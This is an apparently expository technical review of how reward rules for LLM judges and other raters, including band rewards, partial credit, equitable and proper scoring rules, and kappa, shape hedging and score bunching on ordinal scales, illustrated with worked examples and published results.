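The clearest published example of a band reward comes from image rating. In *Q-Insight*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model to rate image quality from 1 to 5, to two decimal places. The label is a mean opinion score, the average of many people's ratings. The model receives a reward of 1 if its rating is less than 0.35 from the label and 0 otherwise. It also receives a separate reward for using the right format.

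They chose a right-or-wrong reward partly to avoid extremely large or small values, and added the tolerance so the rating could vary within an acceptable range. Some tolerance is hard to avoid because there are 401 possible ratings from 1.00 to 5.00, and a model that had to match the label exactly would almost never receive a reward.

The end-of-scale result still applies, but only over a small part of the range. A rating of 4.95 earns the reward for labels above 4.60, while 4.66 earns it for labels above 4.31, so the higher rating never does better. This probably matters little for most pictures, since an average over many people is seldom so close to the maximum. Averaging also means that the model's uncertainty is about the average, which may be easy to predict even when people disagree strongly about a picture. If the model's belief about that average is symmetric with a single peak,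 the best rating is the centre of that belief for any tolerance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues retrained the model with six tolerances and tested it on seven collections of images. They report Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation between ratings and labels is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which compares only their order. On KonIQ, the collection that supplied the training images, the results were:

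| Tolerance | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.918 | 0.900 |
| 0.25 | 0.929 | 0.911 |
| 0.30 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| 0.35 | 0.933 | 0.916 |
| 0.40 | 0.930 | 0.912 |
| 0.50 | 0.928 | 0.906 |

The Pearson correlation, averaged over all seven collections, lies between 0.796 and 0.808, with no steady trend. The paper concludes that performance doesn't depend on careful tuning of the tolerance. That is a fair conclusion about correlation, but it doesn't show whether the model hedges, because the distortions that a band reward encourages barely affect correlation.

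Suppose five answers have labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge reports 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. The judge uses only half the scale's range, yet both correlations are 1. If a judge limited to whole numbers reports 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, it never uses the end scores, and both correlations are still 0.95. Both judges would also earn full reward under a rule that gives full credit for scores within ±1 of the label.

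*MR-IQA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pearson correlation depends only on the gaps between pairs of ratings and the gaps between the corresponding labels, so adding the same amount to every rating leaves it unchanged. The paper also points out that neither correlation measures how uncertain a prediction is.

In one example from their paper, a model they retrained with *Q-Insight*'s reward gave 3.67 to two pictures labelled 3.75 and 3.35. The errors of 0.08 and 0.32 are both within the tolerance, so both ratings would earn full reward, and telling the pictures apart would earn no more. In a second pair, from a collection it hadn't been trained on, the model gave 3.83 to pictures labelled 2.96 and 2.32. Those ratings fall far outside the tolerance, so they are plain errors. We can't tell how common either pattern is from two pairs selected to illustrate a rival method.

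The headline results of *Q-Insight* are also weak evidence for the band reward itself, because the full model learned to rate images and identify types of damage together. Its average Pearson correlation was 0.806. A version trained on ratings alone reached 0.765, below the 0.786 of DeQA-Score, an earlier model trained by supervised learning.

A direct test of hedging would need items where the judge's belief about the label is skewed. If a picture's label is probably about 4 but could be much lower, widening the tolerance should lower the rating. Detecting that shift would require the ratings themselves, grouped by the kind of uncertainty, because correlations over a whole collection don't show it.

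### Half credit in *FairJudge*

The 2-1-0 score reward in *FairJudge* gives half credit for a one-point miss, so all the results for a = 0.5 apply. If the judge assigns a label more than half of the probability, reporting that label maximizes its expected reward. At the top of the scale, reporting the highest score has a higher expected reward than reporting the score below it only if the highest score is more likely than the next two combined.

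In the same stage of training, Yang and colleagues also teach the judge to compare two answers, with a reward of 2 for the correct verdict (first wins, second wins or tie) and 0 otherwise. This exact-match reward encourages the judge to report the verdict it considers most likely. The stage is meant to make the judge's scores and comparisons agree, but the two rewards encourage it to report different summaries of its belief.

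A judge might compare the answer with the missing warning to one whose label is certain to be 4. With half credit, the best score for the first answer is also 4, so the scores tie. In a direct comparison, the first answer wins with probability 0.40, ties with 0.25 and loses with 0.35, so the best verdict is that it wins. A judge that followed both incentives perfectly would contradict itself by scoring the answers equally but declaring the first one better. Rewarding only exact matches on the scores would make the best scores 5 and 4 and remove this conflict, although it wouldn't guarantee that scores and verdicts agree for every pair of beliefs.

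Yang and colleagues found that agreement between scores and comparisons on their benchmark rose from 60.6 percent of cases before training to 65.5 percent after. In their experiments, they removed whole stages of training but didn't vary the shape of the score reward, so it's unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the rewards.

### A bonus for wide gaps in *JudgeLRM*

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen and colleagues have the judge score two answers from 1 to 10, and its reward is the sum of three terms. The first is 2 if the two scores are in the same order as the labels and −1.5 if they aren't. The second, the absolute term, is the accuracy reward of 1.0, 0.6 or 0 described earlier, which amounts to stepped credit with a = 0.6 for errors that total up to two points. The third, the confidence term, adds 0.2 when the order is right and the gap between the judge's scores is at least as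 large as the gap between the labels.

Chen and colleagues wanted the confidence term to produce more decisive, polarized scores on hard cases. They apply it only when the order is right, so that the judge doesn't widen its scores blindly. But this condition doesn't limit the gap once the judge has settled on an order. The judge loses the bonus when the gap is too small but not when it is too large, so only the absolute term discourages overly wide gaps.

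When the judge is certain, that is enough. If the labels are sure to be 7 and 5, reporting them earns 1.2 from the last two terms, while reporting 8 and 5 earns 0.8. Uncertainty changes the result. Suppose the first answer's label is certainly 8, and the second's is 7 with probability 0.4, 6 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.3:

| Report | Absolute term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
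| 8 and 7 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 8 and 6 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 8 and 5 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The order is right in every case, so the first term makes no difference. Adding the confidence term changes the best report from 8 and 7, the most likely pair of labels, to 8 and 5, a gap of 3 when the expected gap is 1.9.

The exaggeration grows as the evidence gets weaker. If the judge knows only that the first answer is better and considers all 45 possible pairs of labels equally likely, the average gap is 3.7 points, but reporting 9 and 2, a gap of 7, is among the best reports. So the term does reward exaggerated gaps, most reliably when the judge knows least about the size of the difference.

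The experiments don't show whether the trained judge learned to exaggerate the gaps between its scores, because the test counts only which answer won or whether they tied. Removing the absolute and confidence terms together lowered agreement with human annotators from 78.3 to 75.8 percent and the F1 score from 75.1 to 70.4, so their separate effects are unknown. In the paper's worked example, the judge gives scores of 2 and 9, but the human annotators recorded only a winner, so there is no human gap to compare with the judge's.

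### Why trainers give partial credit anyway

The main argument for partial credit is that exact matches can be too rare to learn from. *Q-Insight* and *JudgeLRM* both train with GRPO on groups of eight samples per item. If each sample has a 10 percent chance of matching the label, all eight miss 43 percent of the time, and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. If 30 percent of samples land within one point and the reward also gives credit for near misses, only 6 percent of groups are all zeros. Chen and colleagues give this sparsity as their reason for the absolute term.

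The second argument concerns noisy labels. Suppose an answer deserves a 5, and annotators give it a 5 60 percent of the time, a 4 25 percent and a 3 15 percent. Under exact match, a judge that correctly reports 5 earns nothing on 40 percent of its labels. Half credit for being one point off cuts that to 15 percent and keeps 5 as the best report, with an average reward of 0.725 against 0.625 for a 4. A ±1 band, which gives full credit for being one point off, also cuts it to 15 percent, but makes 4 the best report, with an average of 1.00 against 0.85 for a 5.

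Noise that is symmetric around the right score wouldn't change the judge's report under either reward. But noise can't be symmetric at the ends of the scale, because there is no score above a 5 or below the minimum. A reward that tolerates noise therefore most easily leads the judge to hedge on very good and very bad answers.

The published results modestly support these arguments. Performance in *JudgeLRM* dropped when both extra terms were removed, which suggests that finer credit helped, though the confidence term may account for some of the drop. In *Q-Insight*, a tolerance of 0.15 did almost as well as tolerances two or three times as wide, which suggests that making the reward easier to earn had little effect beyond that point.

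A trainer who wants the most likely score can keep a at or below one half, which preserves much of the benefit of partial credit and confines the damage to items without a majority label. The trainer could also start with generous partial credit, while exact matches are rare, and lower it as the judge improves, so that the final incentive is close to exact match. Full credit for a score one point off makes sense only when that score is as good as a correct one to whoever uses the scores. In that case, the prompt should ask for the score most likely to be within a point.

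## Why a judge's scores can bunch on a few values across a dataset

A judge can report honestly on every item and still give nearly every item the same score. Weak evidence and unequal label frequencies are enough to cause this bunching, and band rewards add to it by making the end scores unattractive.

### One weak signal

Suppose 5 percent of the answers in a dataset have the label 1, 10 percent have a 2, 20 percent a 3, 45 percent a 4 and 20 percent a 5. The judge can tell only whether an answer looks good or bad, which is an unreliable guide to its label. An answer labelled 1 looks good 30 percent of the time, and this rises by ten percentage points per label to 70 percent for a 5.

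After a signal, the judge's belief in each label is the label's frequency times the chance of that signal given the label, divided by the sum of these products over all labels. For an item that looks good, the product for label 5 is 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the sum over all five labels is 0.565, so the chance that the item is a 5 is about 25 percent.

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
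| Frequency | 5% | 10% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Belief if the answer looks good | 2.7% | 7.1% | 17.7% | 47.8% | 24.8% |
| Belief if the answer looks bad | 8.0% | 13.8% | 23.0% | 41.4% | 13.8% |

Under exact match, the best report is 4 after either signal. Half credit for a one-point miss doesn't change that, because after a bad signal a 4 earns 0.60 on average and a 3 earns 0.51. Absolute error also gives 4 both times, because the median is 4 after either signal. Only squared error gives different reports, because the mean is 3.85 after a good signal and 3.39 after a bad one, which round to 4 and 3.

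Three of these four rewards therefore train the judge to give every answer a 4, although 55 percent of the labels are not 4. Each 4 honestly reports the mode or median of the judge's belief. The judge's two beliefs give every label a different probability, but the differences are too small to change the best single score under these rewards.

Stronger evidence would change the judge's score. Under exact match, reporting a 5 beats reporting a 4 only if the signal is more than 2.25 times as likely for a 5 as for a 4, because 4s are 2.25 times as common. Reporting a 1 beats reporting a 4 only if the signal is more than nine times as likely for a 1 as for a 4. The good signal here is only 1.17 times as likely for a 5 as for a 4. So a narrow range of scores may mean that the judge gets little evidence from the answers, and changing the reward won't give it better evidence.

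### Paying more for rare labels

A trainer who dislikes the bunching might pay more for matching rare labels. If the reward for an exact match is 1 divided by the label's frequency, matching a 1 earns 20 and matching a 4 earns about 2.2. The average reward for reporting r after signal s is then

P(r | s) / P(r) = P(s | r) / P(s)

The denominator on the right is the same for every report, so the judge does best by choosing the label under which the signal was most likely. It gives a good-looking answer a 5, because answers labeled 5 are the most likely to look good, and it gives a bad-looking answer a 1.

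This stops the scores from bunching on 4 because the reward now elicits the label that makes the evidence most likely (the maximum-likelihood estimate). That label can be very improbable. After a bad signal, the judge reports 1, which has an 8 percent chance of being right, even though 4 has a 41 percent chance. Over the whole dataset, exact matches fall from 45 percent to 17.5 percent, and the average error rises from 0.75 points to 1.69.

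Gneiting's result on weighted errors also implies that the weights cancel the label frequencies, so the judge reports the mode of the belief it would have if all five labels were equally common. This is useful if the training set's proportions are an accident of how it was collected and the judge will later grade a different mix, but misleading if the proportions are representative and the prompt asks for the most likely score. A compromise doesn't necessarily help. Weighting by the inverse square root of the frequency, for example, leaves both best reports at 4.

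### Equitable scores in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have debated the same trade-off for decades. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) traces the usual definition of an "equitable" score to Gandin and Murphy (1992), who required that all constant forecasts earn the same average score under the long-run frequencies of the outcomes. Exact match is not equitable, since always answering 4 averages 0.45 in the example and always answering 1 averages 0.05. With inverse-frequency weights, every constant answer averages exactly 1.

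Gandin and Murphy were motivated by a similar problem in monthly rainfall forecasts with three ordered categories. They complained that a penalty that grew with the size of the miss led forecasters to predict near-normal rainfall more often than it occurred. That penalty is absolute error, so it elicits the median.

Gerrity's score, also from 1992, is a popular equitable alternative that respects the order of the categories. It adds up a penalty for each boundary between neighbouring categories that separates the forecast from the outcome. The penalty for forecasting too low is larger when outcomes above the boundary are rare, and the penalty for forecasting too high is larger when outcomes below it are rare. Under these weights, the forecaster should go above a boundary whenever the probability that the outcome lies above it exceeds the long-run frequency of such outcomes.

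After a good signal, the judge puts the chances that the label is above 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 97, 90, 73 and 25 percent. The corresponding frequencies are 95, 85, 65 and 20 percent. Every chance is above its frequency, so the best report is 5. After a bad signal, every chance is below its frequency, so the best report is 1. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so 5 would still be the best report if all four chances were only a tenth of a percentage point above their frequencies.

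The best report therefore depends on what is normal for the dataset as well as on the judge's belief. Taggart and Loveday describe a weather system that crosses nine places, each with the same 65 percent chance of rain and median of 2.5 mm. Under one equitable score, the best single forecast falls from 11.6 mm in the driest climate to 0 mm in the wettest. A judge trained with such a score could hold the same belief about two answers but score them differently because they came from datasets with different mixes of labels.

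Equitable scores don't reliably make forecasts as varied as outcomes, either. In a second experiment with three equally common categories, forecasts based on the mean used the middle category too often, and forecasts that were best under the equitable scores used it too rarely. The judge in the good/bad example would also overcorrect, giving a 1 to 43.5 percent of the answers when only 5 percent have that label.

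Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) had already raised practical objections in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. They point out that for an event that happens less than 1 percent of the time, an equitable score favours a warning whenever the chance passes 1 percent, which leads to many false alarms. The penalties also contain reciprocals of the observed frequencies, so they become unstable when a category is rare. If 1s were rare in a judge's training set, the weight on every 1 would depend on a handful of examples.

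Taggart and colleagues propose fixing the relative penalties for forecasts that are too high and too low, which elicits a fixed quantile of the belief. If the penalty for scoring an answer too high is one and a half times the penalty for scoring it too low, the best report is the lowest score with at least 40 percent of the probability at or below it. That score is 4 after a good signal and 3 after a bad one, so the two kinds of answer get different scores, and a reader can say what each score means without knowing the label frequencies.

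### Do equitable scores prevent hedging?

Some meteorologists have recommended equitable scores because they supposedly discourage hedging. Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, starts from the forecasters' definition of hedging as any departure from the forecaster's own judgement. In a set of slides, *Playing the score*, Jolliffe observes that a forecaster whose beliefs are probabilities has to depart from them to name one category, so every such forecast is hedged by that definition.

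The slides nevertheless offer the conjecture that equitability makes hedging impossible for forecasts of categories. This holds in one sense for Peirce's 1884 score for yes-or-no events, where switching some "yes" forecasts to "no", or the reverse, lowers the score. Jolliffe then asks whether forecasters can diverge from their true beliefs in any other way.

Taggart and Loveday point out that a switching test of this kind relabels forecasts after the outcomes are known, so it doesn't show which forecast has the best expected score beforehand. Before the outcome is known, an equitable score can favour an improbable category. In the sense of hedging used here for judges, the 5 and the 1 in the example are both hedges, though bold rather than cautious ones.

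The conflict is sharper for judges that report probabilities, because no score can be both equitable and strictly proper. When the judge's belief equals the long-run frequencies, equitability requires every report to get the same average score, while strict propriety requires the honest report to score higher than any other. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved a version of this for smooth scores on yes-or-no events. They concluded that propriety matters more for probability forecasts, but still considered equitability highly relevant to forecasts of categories. Taggart and Loveday have since built scores that are equitable and proper, but not strictly proper, and badly misstated distributions can tie with the honest one.

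### Agreement measured over a whole dataset

Researchers often test judges with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares two averages. The observed disagreement, O, is the average squared gap between each report and its label. The expected disagreement, E, is the average squared gap if someone paired the reports with the labels at random. Kappa is 1 − O/E. *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* (2016) explains that kappa is therefore 1 for complete agreement and 0 for a judge no better than chance.

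O is an ordinary per-item penalty, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) also notes, but E depends on how often the judge uses each score. E equals the variance of the reports, plus the variance of the labels, plus the squared difference between their means. A judge can therefore raise kappa by making larger errors, provided that E grows by a larger proportion than O.

The good/bad example shows the effect:

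| Reports after good and bad signals | Exact matches | Average squared error | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 45% | 1.25 | 0 | undefined |
| 4 and 3 | 37% | 1.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 5 and 2 | 20% | 2.67 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 5 and 1 | 17.5% | 4.31 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

No pair of reports has a higher kappa than 5 and 2. Changing the reports from 4 and 3 to 5 and 2 multiplies the squared error by 2.31 and the expected disagreement by 2.42. Kappa is zero for a judge that always answers 4, even if 4 is a sensible answer for each item, and it favours reports that are more spread out than the evidence warrants.

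Pearson correlation also penalizes constant reports but, as with the image ratings, doesn't depend on which part of the scale the judge uses. If the judge receives only two signals, any pair of scores gives the same correlation as long as the answers that look good get the higher score.

Neither measure fits the reward table R(r, y), in which a report's reward depends only on that report and its label. With kappa, the value of a 5 on one essay depends on the scores the judge gave to other essays, so a belief about one essay doesn't determine the best report for it. This matters when kappa is used as a reward. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) describes an essay grader trained with GRPO, whose reward includes kappa over its 64 most recent outputs, kappa across the separate traits of each essay, and a penalty for squared error.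 The squared error pulls each report towards the mean of the belief, while the 64-output kappa rewards spreading reports out. The scores the grader should settle on depend on the balance between these two terms.

### Clock drawings scored by untrained judges

General-purpose models can bunch their scores without any training as judges, and a clinical audit shows where on the scale their errors fall. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several such models score the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment in which people draw a clock showing 11:10. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). The audit used 597 drawings, with 97 at score 0 and 100 at each other score. The language models were given each drawing and a written rubric. They had no training on the task and, in the main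 test, saw no scored examples. The audit compared them with vision models trained on drawings and labels from the same source.

GPT-5 came within a point of the label on 92 percent of the drawings, about the same as the best trained vision model at 91 percent. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings labelled 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 labelled 5. Overall, 34.0 percent of its scores were wrong in the direction of the middle of the scale, against 25.6 percent for the vision model. Some of this is unavoidable for any rater, since a wrong score for a 0 can only be too high and a wrong score for a 5 can only be too low.

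Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can perceive extreme quality but tends not to report it. As evidence, they cite that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings labelled 4 but to only 22 of those labelled 5. Those numbers fit at least as well with GPT-5 having only weak evidence about quality, as in the good/bad example. If it gives a 5 to about a quarter of each group, it can barely tell a 4 from a 5. Their conclusion has better support at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the drawings labelled 0 and to only 2 of those labelled 1. It could tell many of these drawings apart but still underused the lowest score.

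Zhang and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. Adding thirty scored examples, five per score, raised GPT-5's accuracy on drawings labelled 5 from 22 to 52 percent, but on those labelled 0 only from 35 to 41 percent. Removing the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, cut accuracy on the 5s to 5 percent. They suggest, but didn't test, that training on human preferences taught the models people's dislike of extreme ratings.

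### Center-class hedging and cross-entropy

In *Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss*, Kandel (2026) studies small neural networks that predict ordered classes. These networks tend to choose the middle class when the true class is extreme, which Kandel calls "center-class hedging". Kandel's Center-Hedging Rate is the share of items with an extreme label for which the network's most probable class is the middle one. A broader version also includes items whose label is next to an extreme.

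The usual training loss for such networks is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Kandel compared it with a new loss that adds a penalty for probability near the middle when the label is far from it. Averaged over five runs, the broader rate changed as follows:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| Red wine quality | 0.229 | 0.211 |
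| White wine quality | 0.334 | 0.137 |
| Abalone age | 0.100 | 0.055 |

The rates on red wine are hard to interpret because its six classes have no single middle one. On abalone, a variant that penalizes only the classes between the label and the middle reduced the narrower rate from 0.074 to zero in every run.

Kandel's explanation is that the middle class minimizes expected loss when the penalty grows symmetrically with distance. That can be true of absolute or squared error, but cross-entropy doesn't depend on the distance between classes. Kandel notes elsewhere in the paper that cross-entropy penalizes misplaced probability equally whether it falls in the middle or at the opposite extreme. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, so the network minimizes its expected loss by reporting its full belief distribution, not by moving probability to the middle.

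The good/bad example suggests a simpler explanation. If middle labels are common and the measurements barely help predict a wine's quality, the middle class may be the most probable one even for an excellent wine, and an honest judge would report it. Kandel says the clearest gains come from datasets with many middle labels, which fits this explanation. Abalone is a poor example of such a dataset, though, because its seven classes are quantiles and the two extreme classes supply about 266 of roughly 835 test items, slightly more than an equal share. Small networks trained on limited data can also miss the best output, so some of the hedging may be ordinary error.

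A lower Center-Hedging Rate isn't necessarily an improvement, because a network that never chose the middle class would score zero. Kandel reports that on white wine the variant removes probability from the middle without necessarily moving it to the correct extremes, and that the new loss is not strictly proper. The variant raised kappa on all four datasets, including from 0.530 to 0.594 on white wine. But kappa can rise when reports spread out more than the evidence supports, so the increase is weak evidence that the networks' probabilities became more honest.

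### What bunching costs when scores become rewards

Ties waste training when a judge's scores are used as GRPO rewards for another model, because a group with identical rewards provides no training signal (*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, 2026).

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured how often rewards tied within groups of eight answers to medical and scientific questions. Their judges gave a true-or-false verdict on each item of a rubric, and the weighted verdicts made up the reward. Between 26 and 69 percent of answer pairs tied, and between 3 and 39 percent of groups had eight identical rewards, depending on the models, the subject and how the judges were asked for verdicts. The highest figures came from a judge that assessed medical answers without explaining its verdicts.

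These ties come from coarse verdicts, so they don't measure bunching on a 1–5 scale, but the loss to the trained model is the same. Replacing the verdicts with 0–10 ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. The trained models then did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate than the verdicts.

In the good/bad example, a judge that always answers 4 produces only ties. If it answers 4 and 3, and the eight answers in a group are independent draws from the dataset, 51 percent of pairs tie and only about 1 percent of groups have eight identical scores. Real groups would tie more often, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Answering 5 and 1 produces as many ties as 4 and 3. It also has almost exactly the same effect on the trained model, because GRPO divides reward differences by the spread of rewards in the group, which cancels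 the wider gap. The exaggeration that inverse-frequency weights encourage therefore gains nothing here over an honest rounded mean. A judge that reported its full belief would do at least as well, because the trainer could calculate the means, 3.85 and 3.39, and use them as rewards.

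## Proper scoring rules for ordered outcomes

A judge can also report its whole belief, which on a 1–5 scale means five probabilities that add up to 1. The reported probabilities are q(1) to q(5), and those the judge actually believes are p(1) to p(5). A scoring rule turns the report and the label into a reward or a penalty. The rule is proper if, whatever the belief, the honest report q = p does at least as well on average as any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average.

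*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. The reward is 1 if the label with the highest reported probability is correct, and 0 otherwise. With the split belief from earlier sections, p = (0.34, 0.08, 0.06, 0.21, 0.31), an honest report and a report of 100 percent for label 1 both have an expected reward of 0.34, so the judge has no incentive to reveal its uncertainty.

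The linear score, which favoured false certainty in the earlier yes-or-no example, isn't proper. With five labels, the reward is the probability the judge reported for the actual label. The honest report gets an average reward of 0.27, less than the 0.34 from reporting 100 percent for label 1.

### Four strictly proper rules

Let Q(k) = q(1) + … + q(k) be the reported probability that the label is k or lower, and let 1(y ≤ k) equal 1 if the label y is k or lower and 0 if it is higher. On a five-point scale, the four best-known rules are:

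| Rule | Score when the label is y | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | penalty of −ln q(y) | 0 to infinity |
| Brier | penalty of [1 − q(y)]² plus q(i)² for every other label i | 0 to 2 |
| Spherical | reward of q(y) / √[q(1)² + … + q(5)²] | 0 to 1 |
| Ranked probability score (RPS) | penalty of [Q(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]², summed over k = 1 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

Some authors divide the RPS by the number of cut-offs, here four, so that it runs from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect the best report.

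The first three rules are strictly proper. For the Brier score, the average penalty is the sum of [q(i) − p(i)]² plus an amount that doesn't depend on the report, so it is smallest only when q = p. For the spherical score, the average reward is the length of the vector p times the cosine of the angle between p and q. It is largest only when the vectors point the same way, which requires q = p because the probabilities in each add up to 1. For the logarithmic score, reporting q instead of p raises the average penalty by the sum of p(i) ln[p(i)/q(i)]. Because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, this increase is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

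There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery prove, under mild conditions, that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the average reward for honesty is a strictly convex function of the belief. With a reward table for single scores, the best achievable average reward, plotted against the belief, is a surface with at most five flat faces, one for each score. Under a strictly proper rule, that surface curves everywhere, so no two beliefs share a best report.

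### The RPS as a set of yes-or-no forecasts

The RPS treats a report on a five-point scale as four yes-or-no forecasts: whether the label is 1 or lower, 2 or lower, 3 or lower, and 4 or lower. Let F(k) be the probability of "k or lower" under the judge's belief. If the judge reports Q(k), its average squared error on that forecast is

F(k)[1 − Q(k)]² + [1 − F(k)]Q(k)² = [Q(k) − F(k)]² + F(k)[1 − F(k)]

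Only [Q(k) − F(k)]² depends on the report, and it is zero only when Q(k) = F(k). The judge minimizes all four errors at once by reporting its belief. No other report does this, because the cumulative probabilities determine the individual ones: q(k) = Q(k) − Q(k − 1). The RPS is therefore strictly proper.

For the split belief, the cumulative probabilities are 0.34, 0.42, 0.48 and 0.69. The average RPS of an honest report is the sum of F(k)[1 − F(k)], which is 0.2244 + 0.2436 + 0.2496 + 0.2139 = 0.9315. If the judge puts all its probability on 4, its reported cumulative probabilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the average RPS is 0.34 + 0.42 + 0.48 + 0.31 = 1.55.

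That is also the average absolute error for a report of 4, because the RPS of a single score equals its absolute error. When a judge puts all its probability on score r, its cumulative probabilities jump from 0 to 1 at r, while those of the outcome jump from 0 to 1 at the label y. The two differ at exactly |r − y| cut-offs, with a squared error of 1 at each. A judge that may name only one score should therefore name the median, which minimizes expected absolute error.

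When the same restriction puts all of a judge's probability on one score, the Brier penalty is 0 for a match and 2 for a miss, and the spherical reward is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Both rules therefore reward only an exact match, so the best single score is the mode. The logarithmic penalty is infinite for any miss, so every single score has an infinite average penalty unless the judge is certain.

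*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) gives another formula for the RPS that shows how it discourages false certainty. For two scores drawn independently from the reported distribution, the RPS is the average distance between a drawn score and the label, minus half the average distance between the two drawn scores.

Under the split belief, training on the distance to the label alone would favour putting all the probability on the median. That distance averages 1.863 for the honest report and 1.55 for a report of 100 percent for 4. Subtracting half the report's spread lowers the honest report's penalty to 0.9315 and leaves the certain report's at 1.55.

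### What an inaccurate report costs

The four rules agree on the best report, but they can rank inaccurate reports differently. Suppose a judge with the split belief makes one of two false reports, moving five percentage points of probability either from label 3 to label 2 or from label 1 to label 5. The table shows how much worse each false report scores on average than the honest one. The units differ between rules, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

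| False report | Brier | RPS | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points moved from 3 to 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0687 | 0.0047 |
| Five points moved from 1 to 5 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0077 | 0.0048 |

The Brier score penalizes the two reports equally because it depends only on the size of the error at each label. Under the RPS, moving probability from 1 to 5 incurs four times the penalty of moving it from 3 to 2, because it makes all four cumulative probabilities wrong instead of one. The logarithmic score penalizes the move from 3 to 2 more. That move cuts the probability of label 3 from 6 percent to 1 percent, and the logarithmic score is sensitive to ratios, so it penalizes errors on unlikely labels heavily.

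All these penalties are small. The RPS of the honest report varies between 0.62 and 1.14 depending on the label, while moving five points from 1 to 5 adds only 0.01 to its average. A rule can make honesty optimal while barely penalizing slight departures from it.

The rules also differ in how they treat overconfidence. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) compares yes-or-no forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. The logarithmic score gives a better score to the less confident forecast, the spherical score gives a better score to the more confident one, and the Brier score rates them equally. For example, suppose an answer has a 70 percent chance of deserving at least a 4. Compared with an honest report of 70 percent, a report of 60 percent raises the average logarithmic penalty by 0.022 and lowers the average spherical reward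 by 0.013, while a report of 80 percent raises the penalty by 0.028 and lowers the reward by 0.010.

This pattern doesn't hold for every kind of forecast. In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2020) compared two forecasts of a normally distributed quantity. Both had the right centre, but one was too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. The logarithmic and quadratic scores favoured the wide forecast, the continuous version of the RPS favoured the narrow one, and the spherical score rated them equally.

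The logarithmic score is also the only one of the four without an upper limit. A judge that reports 0 percent for a label that then occurs receives an infinite penalty, which can't be used as a training reward. Capping the penalty makes the rule improper. With a cap of 3, a judge with the split belief receives an average penalty of 1.43 if it reports honestly, but 1.35 if it reports 0 percent for labels 2 and 3 and scales up the other three probabilities. Requiring every reported probability to exceed a small minimum is safer, because honest reporting is still optimal for any belief that meets the requirement.

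### Should near misses count?

Football forecasters have argued about whether a scoring rule should depend on the order of outcomes. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, treat a home win, a draw and an away win as an ordered scale, because a team one goal behind needs one goal to draw and two to win. They made up five matches, each with a result and two rival forecasts, and decided which forecast a sound rule should favour.

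In Constantinou and Fenton's fourth match, which the home team wins, models α and β both give the home win 60 percent. Model α gives 30 percent to a draw and 10 percent to an away win, and model β reverses these. The two forecasts have the same Brier score and the same logarithmic score, but the RPS, divided by two, is 0.085 for α and 0.125 for β. Of the rules Constantinou and Fenton tested, only the RPS agreed with their choice of the better forecast in all five matches.

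The usual definition of sensitivity to distance comes from the statistician Staël von Holstein. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013), which proposes paying peer reviewers according to their ranked probability score (RPS), explains that report A is closer to the label than report B if moving some of B's probability towards the label produces A. A distance-sensitive rule must then give A a better score than B.

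The definition supports Constantinou and Fenton's choice in the fourth match, but it doesn't rank the two models in their fifth. In that match, α gives (50, 45, 5) percent, β gives (55, 10, 35), and the home team wins again. Model β gives more probability to a home win, but α gives more to the home team avoiding defeat, so neither is closer in Staël von Holstein's sense. Model α gets the better RPS because its advantage on avoiding defeat is larger than β's advantage on winning.

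#### Evidence from medical images

*Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) makes a similar case for grading medical images. If the true grade is 1 of 3, reports of (¼, ¾, 0) and (¼, 0, ¾) have the same Brier and logarithmic penalties. The second report could lead a doctor to treat a healthy patient as severely ill, and its RPS is twice as high.

Galdran also trained networks to grade heart scans and retinal images. Galdran then ranked their predictions with each rule, removed the worst ones step by step, and measured how well the remaining grades agreed with the labels. On a summary score based on quadratic weighted kappa (higher is better), the RPS reached 14.76 on the heart scans, compared with 13.46 for the Brier score and 13.56 for the logarithmic score. On the retinal images, the RPS reached 17.81, compared with 17.36 for the Brier score and 17.44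 for the logarithmic score.

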